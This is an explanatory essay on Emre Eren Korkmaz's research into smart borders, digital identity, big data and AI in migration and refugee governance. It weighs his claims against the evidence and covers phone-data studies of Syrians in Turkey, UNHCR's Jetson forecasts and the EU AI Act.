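# Emre Eren Korkmaz on AI and digital technologies in migration and refugee governance

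## Korkmaz's work and the technologies he writes about

Emre Eren Korkmaz is a political scientist and research affiliate of the University of Oxford. He writes about how states, companies and aid agencies use digital technology to deal with migrants and refugees, from drones at a sea border to aid agencies' records on people in camps. Most of this writing is critical. He holds that the technologies give governments and large companies power over people who can do little to resist it. He has also consulted for organisations that want to use some of the same technologies, so his publications vary a good deal in tone and method.

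### Career and publications

Korkmaz is affiliated with the Centre on Migration, Policy and Society (COMPAS) at the University of Oxford. He completed his doctorate in international relations at Istanbul University in 2016. He then spent two years as a British Academy Fellow at the Oxford Department of International Development, according to COMPAS's *Emre Eren Korkmaz*, and later became a departmental lecturer on Oxford's master's course in Migration Studies. Outside the university, he founded a research consultancy, the Oxford Centre for Technology and Development. His funders have included the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the Red Cross federation and Facebook, according to *Emre Eren Korkmaz*, a profile on the site of the B40 Network, an association of Balkan cities.

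His early commentary was about blockchain, a digital ledger whose past entries are hard to alter because many computers can hold matching copies. Aid agencies had begun to test it for identity records and payments. In January 2018, in *Blockchain for refugees*, Korkmaz (2018) granted that it might meet some basic needs but doubted that it would free anyone from poverty. He pointed out that most refugees live in poorer countries where local people already face unemployment and harsh working conditions, which a secure digital ID does not change. He also warned that digital identities, bank accounts and phones would let companies, donors and authorities track what refugees choose and want. Much of his later work develops that warning.

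Two reports on Turkey followed, one in 2019 on digital transformation in local government and a Facebook-supported one in 2020 on digital citizenship.

In May 2021 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies published *Digital Identity* (Slavin, Putz and Korkmaz, 2021), a report it had commissioned from Korkmaz's consultancy. The report advises aid organisations on whether and how to adopt digital identification, and is cautiously in favour. *Digital Identity, Virtual Borders and Social Media* (Korkmaz, 2021) collects six chapters on how states use new technology to control migration. Its introduction begins, "Technology remains an area of political struggle" (quoted in a review by Rodríguez Dehli, 2021). The other contributors were Deniz Yetkin Aker, Roxana Akhmetova, Johanna Bankston, Margie Cheesman, Erin Harris, Abdullah Mohammadi, Ruta Nimkar, Emily Savage and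 Aiden Slavin, who also co-wrote the Red Cross report. Tuba Bircan and Korkmaz also published a comment, "Big data for whose sake?", in 2021. Korkmaz wrote the essay *'Smart' borders and the surveillance of refugees* for the British magazine Red Pepper shortly after 27 people drowned in the English Channel in November 2021.

Korkmaz, Bircan and the computer scientist Albert Ali Salah then edited *Data Science for Migration and Mobility* (Salah, Korkmaz and Bircan, 2022), a volume of nineteen articles. They wanted to reach migration scholars who lack the computing tools and data scientists who do not know the questions of migration research. The University of Oxford launched the volume with a seminar after its publication in November 2022. The three editors wrote one chapter together, *New data sources and computational approaches on migration and human mobility* (Salah, Bircan and Korkmaz,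 2022), which surveys the uses and limits of the new data.

Korkmaz's first monograph, *Smart Borders, Digital Identity and Big Data*, appeared as an e-book in December 2023 and in hardback a month later, which is why libraries date it 2024. A paperback came out in 2025. Korkmaz (2023) discusses capitalism first, then data analysis, borders and digital identity. The book's connecting theme is surveillance capitalism, an economic order in which companies profit by collecting and analysing data about people's behaviour. He titled the introduction "Canaries in the coal mine". The canaries are presumably migrants, since he had already written in Red Pepper that many tools of surveillance capitalism reach migrants first and everyone else afterwards.

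He has since written shorter pieces, including a November 2023 blog post with Brittney Butler on using social media data to study the economic impact of that year's earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The post takes a more positive view of big data than the monograph's subtitle, "How Surveillance Technologies Are Used Against Migrants", would suggest. Korkmaz (2024) returned to borders in a February 2024 essay on the war in Gaza, the most recent of the selected publications that COMPAS lists.

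### One journey, four systems

To illustrate the terms in these works, suppose a woman called Amal flees a war. Few people would encounter all of the following systems on one journey, but each exists or has at least been trialled.

Amal first walks towards a smart border, which a state watches and controls with sensors, drones, biometrics, databases and algorithms, often far from the physical line. The system may detect her while she is still miles away. Korkmaz notes that Elbit, an Israeli security company, built a surveillance system in the United States that can detect people 7.5 miles out. The state runs such a system and private firms supply it, among them arms makers such as Airbus and Thales and technology companies such as IBM and Amazon. The system records her image and position. If she carries a phone or has posted about her route on social media, it may collect that data too, since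 Korkmaz lists mobile phones and social media as sources for the American and European borders, alongside drones, satellites and cameras. If officers get hold of her phone, software from Cellebrite, another Israeli company, can read even what she has deleted from it.

The phone records and posts of thousands of people like Amal form big data, researchers' term for very large data sets that computers search for patterns. Salah and colleagues also include the data's variety and the speed at which they accumulate in the definition, and note that in migration research the term refers to anonymised data. The same sources can serve researchers, who want to know how many people are moving and where, and border forces, which may want to identify the person behind a phone.

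All of this can happen before Amal has spoken to any official, and so before she has asked for asylum. Korkmaz starts from this point when he argues that smart borders are military surveillance and that they work by keeping people from ever asking.

Suppose she gets across and reaches a camp, where staff of UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, register her. They record her name and her date and place of birth. They may also take biometrics, which identify a person by bodily features such as fingerprints, irises or the face. Together these give her a digital identity, an electronic record or credential she can use to prove who she is. People in the field use the term loosely. Slavin and colleagues found it applied to a digital copy of a document, to a set of attributes that stand for a person in a transaction, and to a whole system of identifiers. They treat a digital identification system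 as a suite of technologies.

What Amal can do with her record depends on who trusts it. A functional ID gives access to one service or class of services, such as food aid from a particular charity. A foundational ID, such as a passport, is trusted enough to give access to many. UNHCR's refugee credential has gained some of that wider trust. In Egypt, phone companies began accepting it for SIM card purchases in 2018. They needed proof of identity because Know Your Customer (KYC) rules legally require banks and phone companies to verify who their customers are. Without papers that satisfy KYC rules, Amal cannot have a bank account or phone number in her own name.

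Vaccinations, diplomas and aid received can also be added to a digital identity, as Salah and colleagues observe, and it can be used to check for links to criminal organisations. A paper card holds much less, and Amal could lose it or someone could forge it. But no company can read a card in her pocket, which the three authors suspect is one reason companies prefer the digital kind. UNHCR and the aid organisations register people, but phone operators, banks and technology firms often provide the infrastructure because few aid organisations can afford to build their own.

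Some engineers would rather have Amal keep the record herself through self-sovereign identity (SSI), a digital identity that a person holds and controls without an intermediary authority. She would store her credentials in a digital wallet, usually on a smartphone, and decide which organisation sees which item. The Red Cross report tested SSI against actual projects, with mixed results. Aid organisations today keep most records in their own systems. One of these, the World Food Programme's (WFP) SCOPE, held data on more than 20 million aid recipients when Slavin and colleagues wrote.

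Next, Amal needs to eat. In Azraq, a refugee camp in Jordan, refugees have shopped in a supermarket without banknotes. *Beyond the Clip*, a post by Steinacker, a UNHCR official, describes how it works. UNHCR gave WFP access to its biometric database. WFP checks the shopper's identity against it and charges the purchase to her aid. The payments use a private blockchain, which only approved parties can run. The arrangement has saved WFP millions of dollars in bank fees. But Amal has to give her biometrics again, and any system that pays for purchases one by one can also keep a record of them.

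The check in the supermarket works because WFP can use the data UNHCR collected. This is interoperability, the ability of separate organisations' systems to exchange and use the same data. For Amal it can mean registering once instead of telling a painful story to five agencies. Function creep is the use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one it was set up for. By that definition, the Azraq arrangement is also function creep if UNHCR took the biometrics only to register people. Few would object to that use. The worry is that interoperability would also give a police force or an immigration office access to the data later, when Amal can no longer refuse. Interoperability makes function creep easier, and it is hard to see how an aid agency could have much interoperability without some risk of function creep.

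Amal finally reaches a country that examines asylum claims one by one, and lodges hers. Salah and colleagues' glossary helps to explain how her legal position has changed along the way. A migrant is anyone who moves away from their usual place of residence, within a country or across a border, for any reason and any length of time. This umbrella term has no definition in international law, and it has applied to Amal since she left home. An asylum seeker is someone who has asked a country for protection and has not yet received a final decision. If Amal's claim succeeds, she becomes a recognised refugee. Many asylum seekers are never recognised, but in a country with individual procedures every recognised refugee was first an asylum seeker. Korkmaz uses these terms less strictly in his essays. In Red Pepper, he calls the 27 people who drowned in the Channel "refugees", though nobody had ruled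 on their claims.

Software may play a part in the ruling. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or shape an official decision about a person, such as whether to grant a visa or asylum. Korkmaz's example is AVATAR, a lie detector in the form of a kiosk, which the Canadian border agency tested in 2017 for screening and interviewing travellers and judging their credibility. Such a machine would record Amal's answers and whatever signs of lying it is built to look for. Relying on a journalist's account, Korkmaz also counts AVATAR among the automated systems that Canada has used on asylum applications since 2014. However, the 2017 trial is the only use of the machine that he dates, and testing a machine is very different from letting it decide claims. His British example is more certain but concerns visas rather than asylum. The Home Office suspended an algorithm that scored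 applicants' nationalities by risk after two campaign groups, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, challenged it. *Technology at the Borders* (2025) lists both lie detectors and automated decisions on migration applications among the technologies that EU member states are using or testing.

Korkmaz finds the systems in the camp the hardest of the four to judge. He writes that opinion on border technology is clearly divided between people who welcome it because they want fewer arrivals or fewer smugglers and people who reject it to protect the right to asylum. But digital identity is promoted as a way to help migrants, and in *Digital Identity and Surveillance Capitalism*, the monograph's fourth chapter, Korkmaz (2024) observes that most writers on it want to reform the practice and only some reject it outright.

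### Three kinds of evidence

Korkmaz and his co-authors base their claims about journeys like Amal's on political argument, a review of data studies, and interviews combined with case studies. These support different kinds of conclusions, and a reader who treats them as equivalent will trust some claims too much and others too little.

The two essays on borders are political argument, and much of the monograph appears to be too, judging by its chapter titles and its summary of the digital identity chapter. Korkmaz starts from facts about who makes a technology, who buys it and where they use it, and infers whose interests it serves. Readers can check each fact, such as the range of Elbit's system or the list of firms in the business, but someone who accepts them all might still disagree with his conclusions and think, for example, that a state bought its drones mainly to catch smugglers.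 This kind of argument is good at identifying interests that sales brochures leave out and at asking who answers for a system when it fails. It cannot establish how many people a smart border has turned back, or how often an algorithm gets a case wrong.

The 2022 chapter by Salah and colleagues reviews studies that do measure things. One used phone data from more than a million users in Turkey, over 200,000 of them Syrians, to measure how separately refugees and locals live. By comparison, a telephone survey of immigrants in Europe cited in the chapter reached 1,000 people. Studies like the phone study can show what a data source reveals and where it misleads. But the review does not establish how often the methods succeed, because Salah and colleagues chose examples to illustrate possibilities and did not search the literature systematically. In the section on digital identity and corporate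 power, which they call a case study, they argue from the interests of companies, much as the essays do. The data studies earlier in the chapter provide no evidence for that argument.

For the Red Cross report, Slavin and two colleagues consulted 24 people, most of them between early December 2020 and mid-January 2021. Seventeen took part individually and seven in an online focus group. The researchers also examined projects in Kenya, Nepal and Turkey, using public documents and internal ones that the organisations supplied. The report is the best evidence in Korkmaz's work on how such systems perform in practice, because the people who build and run them describe what went wrong, sometimes to their own disadvantage. But it is still an insider's view, since the Red Cross federation drew up the questions and the interviewees included the chief executives of Tykn and Gravity, which sell digital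 identity systems that featured in the case studies. The listed interviewees include aid workers, vendors, researchers and rights advocates, but none is identified as a recipient of aid, so the report is weakest on how someone in Amal's place would view these systems.

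## The argument that smart borders are military surveillance

In his essay on the Gaza war, Korkmaz (2024) claims that states test war technology on migrants and disguise it as border management. He argues that arms and security firms build the tools, which are tested on people with little power to object and then used to find migrants before they can reach a border and ask for asylum. In his view, the tools also militarise the border, which raises the risk of war, and create new weaknesses in states that rely on them. He writes that the first four months of fighting in Gaza prove him right.

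The monograph fits these steps into a theory of capitalism. Scholars have long studied how capitalism uses migrants, for example when employers use them to hold down wages. The first chapter, *Migration and (Surveillance) Capitalism* (Korkmaz, 2024), treats border policy as evidence of how capitalism itself is changing. *Conclusion* (Korkmaz, 2024) describes the change as a cycle. Donor countries give money in the name of humanitarian aid, and research projects spend it on new and usually speculative surveillance tools. Security agencies or UN bodies test the tools on migrants, and companies sell the successful ones to other states. Korkmaz calls this an oligarchic structure because a small network of people in the US, the EU, the UK and Israel runs it and moves from company to company.

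"Surveillance capitalism" is a slightly awkward name for this, because a company that sells watchtowers to a government earns its money from the contract, whether or not it profits from the data. Korkmaz answers that surveillance capitalism is more than a business model, and that mass surveillance has become an intrinsic part of capitalism. This lets the theory cover arms firms, but it also makes the theory hard to test, since almost any sale of surveillance equipment would then count as evidence for it. Korkmaz (2024) makes a closer connection in the third chapter of *Smart Borders*, where he points out that drones, satellites and sensors supply a stream of data on human movement, which analysts compare with older records to predict and prevent the next movement. The border therefore also provides data that help to develop the technology.

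### Arms firms as suppliers

The first step is the easiest to document. The Gaza essay adds Lockheed Martin and Safran to the arms makers already mentioned, and Microsoft, Fujitsu and Accenture to the technology companies. The monograph adds Anduril, a US defence company. Its cameras in Arizona, where Elbit's system also operates, detect all movement within two miles and use AI to tell people from animals. The Mixed Migration Centre's 2025 essay *AI, surveillance and the privatisation of migration management* lists some of the same companies and values the global border industry at 70 billion dollars. It also reports that the EU raised its funding for border policies by 94 percent in its 2021–2027 budget.

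Korkmaz also argues that the same companies make the bombs that force people to flee and the sensors that later detect them. The Mixed Migration Centre essay likewise describes a "circular economy" in which companies profit from displacement and then from containing it. This is a fair description of what some large firms sell. But neither essay identifies a specific group of refugees who fled a company's weapons and were later detected by its sensors, and Amazon and Accenture do not make bombs. Whether a border system is military depends more on what the state does with it than on what else its supplier sells.

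### Testing in Gaza and at European borders

Korkmaz writes that Israeli firms have long advertised border technology as "successfully tested" on Palestinians. He says many of the products were first used to monitor and prevent Palestinian protests, mainly in Gaza, and that the firms then sold the technology to many countries, including the UK, for use against asylum seekers. The Mixed Migration Centre essay makes the same claim and mentions Israeli drones over the Mediterranean and AI surveillance towers on the US–Mexico border.

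The sales and the Israeli army's surveillance of Gaza do not by themselves show that Gaza is a laboratory. An army can use a drone in Gaza, and the manufacturer can sell the same model to a coastguard, without anyone having meant the first use as a test. "Successfully tested" is also a sales slogan. The firms have every reason to exaggerate what their products achieved, and a critic who takes the slogan at face value repeats their advertising. A convincing case would establish, product by product, what the army used, what the firm learned and changed, and who bought the result. Korkmaz does not name a product that went through all these steps. He cites Elbit's system in Arizona and Cellebrite's phone software as examples of what border tools can do, but does not say that either was tried first in Gaza.

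Gaza is also an odd example because the essay is about testing war technology on migrants, and Israel was not watching Gaza to keep out asylum seekers. If everything Korkmaz says about Gaza is right, it shows military tools moving to borders, but it doesn't support his larger worry in the monograph that states try out tools on migrants and then use them on everyone else.

iBorderCtrl, a European lie detector, is better evidence for that worry. The EU's research programme gave the project 4.5 million euros in 2016, according to the *Introduction* to the book *Digital Mobilities and Smart Borders*. An animated policeman on a screen questioned travellers, and software judged from tiny facial movements whether they were lying. The website Bot Populi reports that border posts in Hungary, Greece and Latvia piloted it. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2021) sees this as part of a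 pattern in which governments deliberately run experiments on refugees and migrants that they could not run elsewhere. It says these groups have limited opportunities to challenge the experiments, and quotes the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, who called digital technology in this field "uniquely experimental".

iBorderCtrl matches much of Korkmaz's cycle, with public money, a speculative technology and a trial at the border, although the money came from a research budget and not from humanitarian aid. However, the trial did not go unchallenged. The European Parliament was among its critics, and opponents went to court. This is roughly what Korkmaz recommends in Red Pepper, where he argues that settled citizens still have ways to seek redress and should use them in solidarity with refugees.

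### Preventing the asylum claim

OpenGlobalRights' *Smart borders kill* quotes Article 14 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to seek and enjoy asylum from persecution in other countries. A person usually has to reach another country to claim asylum there, which is why Korkmaz objects to surveillance that begins far from the border.

Korkmaz gives the most detail about the US–Mexico border in *Refugees are at risk from dystopian smart border technology*, published in The Conversation around the end of 2020. He writes that US Customs and Border Protection uses thermal imaging, military drones with facial recognition and fake mobile phone towers. These let it listen to migrants' conversations, look up their social media accounts and locate them before they reach the border. It does not ask for their consent, and he thinks doing the same to citizens would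 probably be a crime.

But detection alone does not stop anybody. A sensor may spot Amal, the refugee in the earlier example, and she may still reach the border. If a patrol meets her after she has crossed, she can ask for asylum, though the officers may break the law and ignore her. If the neighbouring country's police stop her before she crosses, she cannot ask the country she was heading for. So the effect of detection depends largely on who gets the data and what they do with it. Korkmaz gives an example of the second case. The day after the Channel drownings, the British home secretary, Priti Patel, said that the UK had proposed "a very, very significant technology offer" to France. France's use of British technology would keep people from claiming asylum in Britain. A defender of the offer could reply that they are free to claim asylum in France. That is a reasonable answer for France,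 but a much worse one for a country where refugees are in danger.

In the monograph's fourth chapter, Korkmaz also blames smart borders for thousands of deaths. In Red Pepper he goes further and writes that states steer migrants into the most dangerous parts of the desert and the sea so that they die and their deaths deter others. It is quite plausible that people avoid a watched stretch of border and take a deadlier path. Researchers could check this by comparing where the towers stand with where people die, before and after construction, though they would have to separate the effect of the towers from that of fences, patrols and smugglers' decisions. The claim that officials want the deaths is much stronger and would need support from internal documents or testimony, and he offers neither in the Red Pepper essay.

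### What the Gaza war can prove

Korkmaz links militarised borders to war by pointing to the importance of drones in the wars between Armenia and Azerbaijan and between Russia and Ukraine. He expects robots to be on the battlefield soon, because the ones that used to dance in demonstrations now practise sentry duty and shooting. He adds that a state can use border surveillance to spy on its neighbours, and that stronger means of control make it harder to settle disputes by diplomacy.

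The point about spying is the best of these, because a tower with a range of 7.5 miles may well cover part of another country, whatever its owner intends, and that could breed distrust. But the use of drones in Ukraine shows only that armies and border guards buy similar machines. Neither of the wars he names began over the surveillance of migrants, and he does not show that relations between any two neighbours got worse after one of them installed a smart border.

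Korkmaz ends his argument with the attack of 7 October 2023, when Hamas broke out of Gaza through one of the most heavily monitored borders in the world. He argues that virtual borders let a state watch a larger area with fewer staff, but that every such system can malfunction, crash or be hacked. He considers the attack proof that investment in smart borders can leave a country more exposed. He adds that the failure did not hurt the surveillance companies, which went on to profit from the destruction of Gaza.

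This seems to conflict with the rest of the essay, where the same technology is powerful enough to threaten whole societies. Both can be true if the tools work well against families on foot and badly against a trained force that has planned around them. If so, that is a strong argument against buying them for national defence. The attack certainly refutes the belief that sensors can seal a border, but it is harder to say how much of the failure was due to trust in technology. Sensors can work perfectly while commanders misread the enemy or keep too few soldiers nearby, and Korkmaz does not try to separate these causes.

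The war in Gaza does not prove the thesis in the usual sense of the word. It could show that a tool sold for border control is also used in war, but Korkmaz would have to identify the tool. He says that the surveillance technologies contributed to the destruction of Gaza, which is possible, since armies use surveillance to choose targets, but he does not explain how. One war is also not enough to support a general claim that smart borders make war more likely. That would require a comparison with borders that have the technology and stayed peaceful, and with borders where fighting broke out without it.

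### The case for the tools

Governments give more practical reasons than Korkmaz's account of capitalism would suggest. Iazzolino (2025), in *Trading Efficiency for Control*, describes understaffed offices with too many cases and tight budgets, where policymakers hope that AI will clear the backlog and cut costs. He also finds a political motive: as hostility to immigration grows, governments want figures they can use in election campaigns to show they have met their targets. Beduschi (2025), in *Digital Technology*, accepts that AI can take over repetitive tasks, speed up identity checks and help manage borders, but warns that errors and bias can lead to false predictions or misidentify people. Rescue could be added to the familiar argument about smugglers, since a drone that spots a sinking dinghy can help lifeboats find it as well as patrols.

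Korkmaz answers part of this in Red Pepper. He says the expectation that better data would help governments prepare for refugees' arrival has produced smart borders, whose effect so far has been profoundly negative. He also says that talk of software being more impartial than an official hides the interests of capital, which direct how companies develop and use the software. Neither of his two border essays deals with smuggling or rescue on its merits, which is a real gap because someone who cares about refugees might want the drone for those reasons.

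The EU's own forecasting project gives some support to his doubts about preparation. ITFLOWS began in 2020 with a budget of 5 million euros. It built EUMigraTool, which simulates the movements of many individual migrants and uses news, social media and conflict databases to forecast arrivals and tensions with local people. As Iazzolino reports, the project's ethics board warned that governments could misuse the results to profile or segregate migrants, and investigative journalists later published the warnings. Iazzolino also gives a more encouraging example, the Danish Refugee Council's use of predictive AI to anticipate displacement in areas hit by conflict or disaster. But a border force could use the same kind of forecast to decide where to send boats, and Mixed Migration Centre reports that Frontex, the EU's border agency, is interested in predictive analytics for intercepting people.

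### AI in asylum and resettlement decisions

Korkmaz writes less about software that judges applications than about drones. In the Conversation article he writes that the EU, the US and Canada invest in algorithms to automate decisions on visas, asylum and the resettlement of refugees from the country that first sheltered them to another that agrees to take them. He names no resettlement system and gives no error rates. According to its description, Korkmaz's 2021 volume discusses AI in both asylum and resettlement, but the contents list from the publisher, Edward Elgar, credits the chapter on AI in immigration agencies to Erin Harris and Roxana Akhmetova, not to Korkmaz. Rodríguez Dehli, who reviewed the book, took from it that Canada's pilot projects using AI in asylum decisions entrench discrimination, and that states which treat technology as a cure-all erode accountability and the rule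 of law.

Korkmaz quotes Akhmetova's warning that "a rejected claim formed on an erroneous basis can lead to persecution." An error in asylum differs from most other administrative errors because a person sent back to a country where she faces persecution may never get to appeal. Korkmaz traces bias to the people who make the algorithms, whose prejudices lead the software to favour the privileged. He also doubts that refugees can give informed consent, because they cannot refuse surveillance that is kept secret from them, and even the staff who operate the systems reportedly lack the expertise to judge them.

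European experience suggests that software can be unfair even when its programmers are not prejudiced. Germany's migration office tried speech analysis in the late 1990s to help determine which country an asylum seeker came from, and turned to automated speech recognition in 2017. Iazzolino considers the system unreliable because many of the relevant languages have so little recorded speech to train it on. It would then be more likely to misidentify the home country of someone who speaks a poorly recorded dialect, and an official might take the mismatch as a sign that she had lied. According to the Mixed Migration Centre, several EU states have since begun to use dialect recognition but disclose little about how it reaches a result or how an applicant could dispute one.

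Responsibility for mistakes is also often unclear. The Mixed Migration Centre essay observes that the state, the vendor and a subcontractor may each be at fault for a wrongful deportation, and outsiders often cannot tell which. The German Marshall Fund's *Automating Decision-making in Migration Policy* adds that governments often make migration decisions with little public scrutiny, and that caseworkers have some discretion, so even a full account of the algorithm would not fully explain a refusal. Better training data and a right of appeal would help with much of this, but they would not resolve Korkmaz's objection to the use of these systems at the border, where a perfectly accurate system would only be better at keeping people from asking for asylum.

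### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses and imposes duties on others. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. One covers software that supposedly recognises emotions, but only in workplaces and education, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A border guard may therefore still use it on an asylum seeker. In a BBC programme in which Korkmaz also took part, Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights had criticised the EU for seeming to understand the harm and moving to protect its own citizens from it, but not migrants.

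Most of the act's rules for migration are in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses. As adopted in 2024, the list includes lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, tools that help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, and systems that identify people at borders, except those that check travel documents. The act does not forbid these uses, but it requires providers to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

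None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The rules for Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The 2024 text allowed until the end of 2030 for AI in the EU's existing large databases on travellers and asylum seekers. Other EU law, such as data protection law, applies in the meantime.

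The Mixed Migration Centre objects that the EU AI Act does not treat forecasting tools, fingerprint scanners or biometric identification systems as high-risk. The objection is too broad on biometric identification, because the European Commission lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use. It is stronger on forecasting, because a tool like EUMigraTool predicts the movement of groups, while Annex III of the act mostly concerns decisions about individuals.

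The act also exempts systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This is a problem for Korkmaz's thesis, because a government that agreed its border system was military could argue that the act does not apply to it. The exemption depends on what a system is used for, not who built it, so a drone from an arms maker does not qualify if border guards use it to look for people crossing. The Mixed Migration Centre points out that the act does not stop European companies from exporting surveillance systems, even ones the EU bans at home, which is the trade that worries Korkmaz most.

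## What big data can show about migration, and who profits from it

Phone records can help a border force find people, and they can also help a ministry decide where to open a school. The 2022 chapter that Korkmaz wrote with Salah and Bircan is mostly about uses like planning schools. Governments often lack good figures on who moves where, because national surveys are expensive and happen only every few years, and countries define migrants differently. Phone companies collect data all the time, and Salah and colleagues argue that such data can fill gaps but cannot replace surveys and fieldwork. Most of the chapter is about research methods, with a discussion of corporate power near the end.

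### Four kinds of model

Salah and colleagues sort studies by two questions from Hofman and co-authors. The first is whether a study looks at particular factors or tries to predict an outcome. The second is whether it deals with the situation as it stands or with what happens when something changes.

A descriptive model examines particular features of the current situation. The chapter's example is the phone study mentioned earlier, *Segregation and Sentiment* (Marquez, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), which measured how separately Syrians and locals live in Turkey. An explanatory model estimates the effect of changing one factor. Koch and colleagues, for instance, used a huge news archive to study how public debate in the media related to the share of asylum claims that European countries accepted from 2002 to 2016. The label fits this example rather loosely, since a new war can change both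 the news and the strength of people's claims.

Predictive models are judged mainly on whether their answers are right, and much less on whether they explain why. Dietler and colleagues trained one on old Google Earth images to measure the growth of settlements in rural Burkina Faso. An integrative model predicts an outcome from causes that people can understand. Bosetti and colleagues used one to simulate measles outbreaks starting in different Turkish cities. Most locals had been vaccinated and most refugees had not, and phone data showed how much the two groups mixed in each city. More mixing can lower the risk, because an infected refugee who mainly meets vaccinated people has few people to infect.

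### Phone records of Syrians in Turkey

The Marquez and Bosetti studies both used records that the phone company Türk Telekom opened to researchers for the Data for Refugees Challenge. The records include the time of each call or text and the mast that handled it, but not its content. In *Data for Refugees*, Salah, Pentland and colleagues (2018) count 992,457 customers, of whom the company tagged 184,949 as refugees. The larger figures in the 2022 chapter are consistent with the number of phone lines, which is higher because some customers had several.

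The company tagged customers as refugees if they had an ID number for refugees and foreigners, a Syrian passport or a special refugee tariff. *How can big data analytics help understand migrant integration?* (Bircan, Salah and Sirbû, 2023) reports that the tariff alone accounted for 56 percent of the tags. Some tagged customers were therefore not refugees. The organisers welcomed this error as a protection, because nobody could be certain that any single record belonged to a refugee.

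To measure segregation, Marquez and colleagues treated the mast that a person used most between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. as her home. They then calculated a dissimilarity index for each district:

D = ½ Σ |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of refugees and non-refugees who live around mast i, and A and B are their totals in the district. Suppose a district has two masts, and 80 percent of the refugees but 20 percent of the non-refugees live around the first. D is then ½ (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. A score of 0 means the two groups are spread identically, and 1 means they share no area.

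People also meet away from home, so a second version of the index uses the share of time each person spends near each mast. It was usually lower than the first, which suggests that Syrians and Turks mix more during the day than their addresses imply. Among the big cities, Ankara was the most segregated on this measure and Istanbul the least. Marquez and colleagues also found that refugees called locals more in periods when Turkish tweets about Syrians were friendlier, but this does not show which led to the other.

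Bakker and colleagues used related measures to score each city's integration: how much space refugees and locals shared, and what proportion of refugees' calls went to locals. Salah and colleagues report that some cities scored very low in 2017 and that "violent events in 2018 confirmed these insights."

This claim is too strong, because they do not name the cities or count the events. A proper test would compare scores and violence in every city, including low-scoring cities without violence and high-scoring cities with it. It would also adjust for the number of refugees, because a city with few Syrians will see few attacks on them. The violence also began before 2018. Marquez and colleagues cite a report that violence between the groups tripled from 2016 to 2017, so fear may have kept Syrians away from locals in 2017, the year the scores describe. Geography could matter too. Frydenlund,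 Yilmaz Şener and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Mobile Phone Use Patterns of Refugee-Hosting Provinces in Turkey*, compared phone data with a list of violent events and found that communities near the Syrian border communicate very differently from others.

Even a perfect match would only show that the scores can warn of violence. UN Global Pulse's *Towards an Understanding of Refugee Segregation, Isolation, Homophily and Ultimately Integration* points out that integration also means that refugees have the same rights and access to services as everyone else. Call records do not show whether they do.

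The organisers of the challenge also decided which results the public could see. In the February slides *D4R*, Salah (2019) reports that 61 of 104 proposed projects received the data and that teams submitted 31 reports. The organisers turned away companies with an obvious commercial interest and groups linked to defence. But they also refused reports that named the ruling party, for example in a study of migration and voting, and reports that mentioned illegal work in certain areas, such as building sites run by companies close to the government. Some of these refusals may have spared refugees a backlash. But refugees are easiest to exploit in illegal work, and a research programme meant to benefit them should have been able to discuss it. Under the 2018 rules, the evaluation committee and the researchers could agree to send a sensitive report to the authorities without publishing it.

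### Goat prices in Somalia

UNHCR launched Jetson, its forecasting project in Somalia, in May 2017, after drought returned and field teams asked for a way to predict arrivals. During an earlier crisis, in 2011, staff at the Dollo Ado camps in Ethiopia had spent a whole year's budget for nutritional screening and protection in a few months, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Project Jetson*. Jetson made monthly forecasts of displaced people arriving in each of 18 Somali regions, according to UN Global Pulse, a UN data initiative that supported the work. The models used data on fighting and deaths, wages, prices, unusual weather and past displacement.

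According to Salah and colleagues, models forecasting migration caused by drought worked only after the team added local goat prices. When the first forecasts failed, the researchers interviewed people and learned that families sell their goats before leaving because the animals do not survive the journey to the border. When many families sell at once, the price presumably falls, which would warn of departures before anyone sets out.

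They use the story to show that a machine learning model learns only from the variation in its training data, and that people have to step in when conditions change. The story is a good illustration, but it is weak evidence that Jetson worked well, because they do not report the size of the errors before and after the change. According to UNHCR's *Project Jetson* site, the team chose models by how well they fitted past data and by their average error in later months. UNHCR also warned users that it did not vouch for any analysis based on the predictions.

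The goat price could also stop working as a predictor if a second drought killed most of the herds or aid agencies began paying families in cash, because the same price would then mean something different. Newer forecasts have the same weakness. *Movement Projections Overview* (2024), from the UN's migration agency, IOM, explains that its projections match past displacement to indicators such as conflict and climate and assume the relationship will stay similar. UNHCR (2026) has since described a model of displacement risk for squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres across East, Central and West Africa. It chose these regions partly because displacement data existed for them, so a place where nobody counts displaced people is less likely to get a forecast.

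### Who is missing from the data

Salah and colleagues repeat the common claim that big data covers everyone who uses a technology, not just a sample. The Turkish records did not cover all mobile users, because Türk Telekom had only about a quarter of the market. *Migrant by Proxy*, which Bircan and Salah wrote with Sîrbu and two other researchers in 2026, argues that digital traces only stand in for migrants, and that researchers who use them partly decide who counts as a migrant.

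Their simplest example is the SIM card, which researchers using phone data have to assume represents one person. But families share phones, children cannot own a line, and many women use a line registered to a husband, father or brother. In the Turkish data, 75 percent of the customers tagged as refugees were registered as male. If a woman flees with a phone in her husband's name, the records show her journey as his. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct this.

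Even more people drop out of social media data. The 2022 chapter describes how researchers estimate the number of migrants in a country from the location or language of tweets. Bircan and colleagues cite a later Twitter study that started with 59.4 million profiles and had 4,940 migrants left after filtering. The platform has also ended the free data access that academics relied on. Google searches can give early signs that people plan to migrate, but some people who search for visa rules never leave, and Google can change its search system at any time. Salah and colleagues compare this with Google Flu, which tracked flu searches and became a cautionary example in the field.

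Satellite images can provide data on migration even where people don't own phones. Quinn and colleagues used them to detect shelters automatically in 13 settlements in Sudan, Nigeria and Iraq, much faster than people could have done it by hand. But the images don't show how many people sleep in each shelter, or whether they came from the next village or another country.

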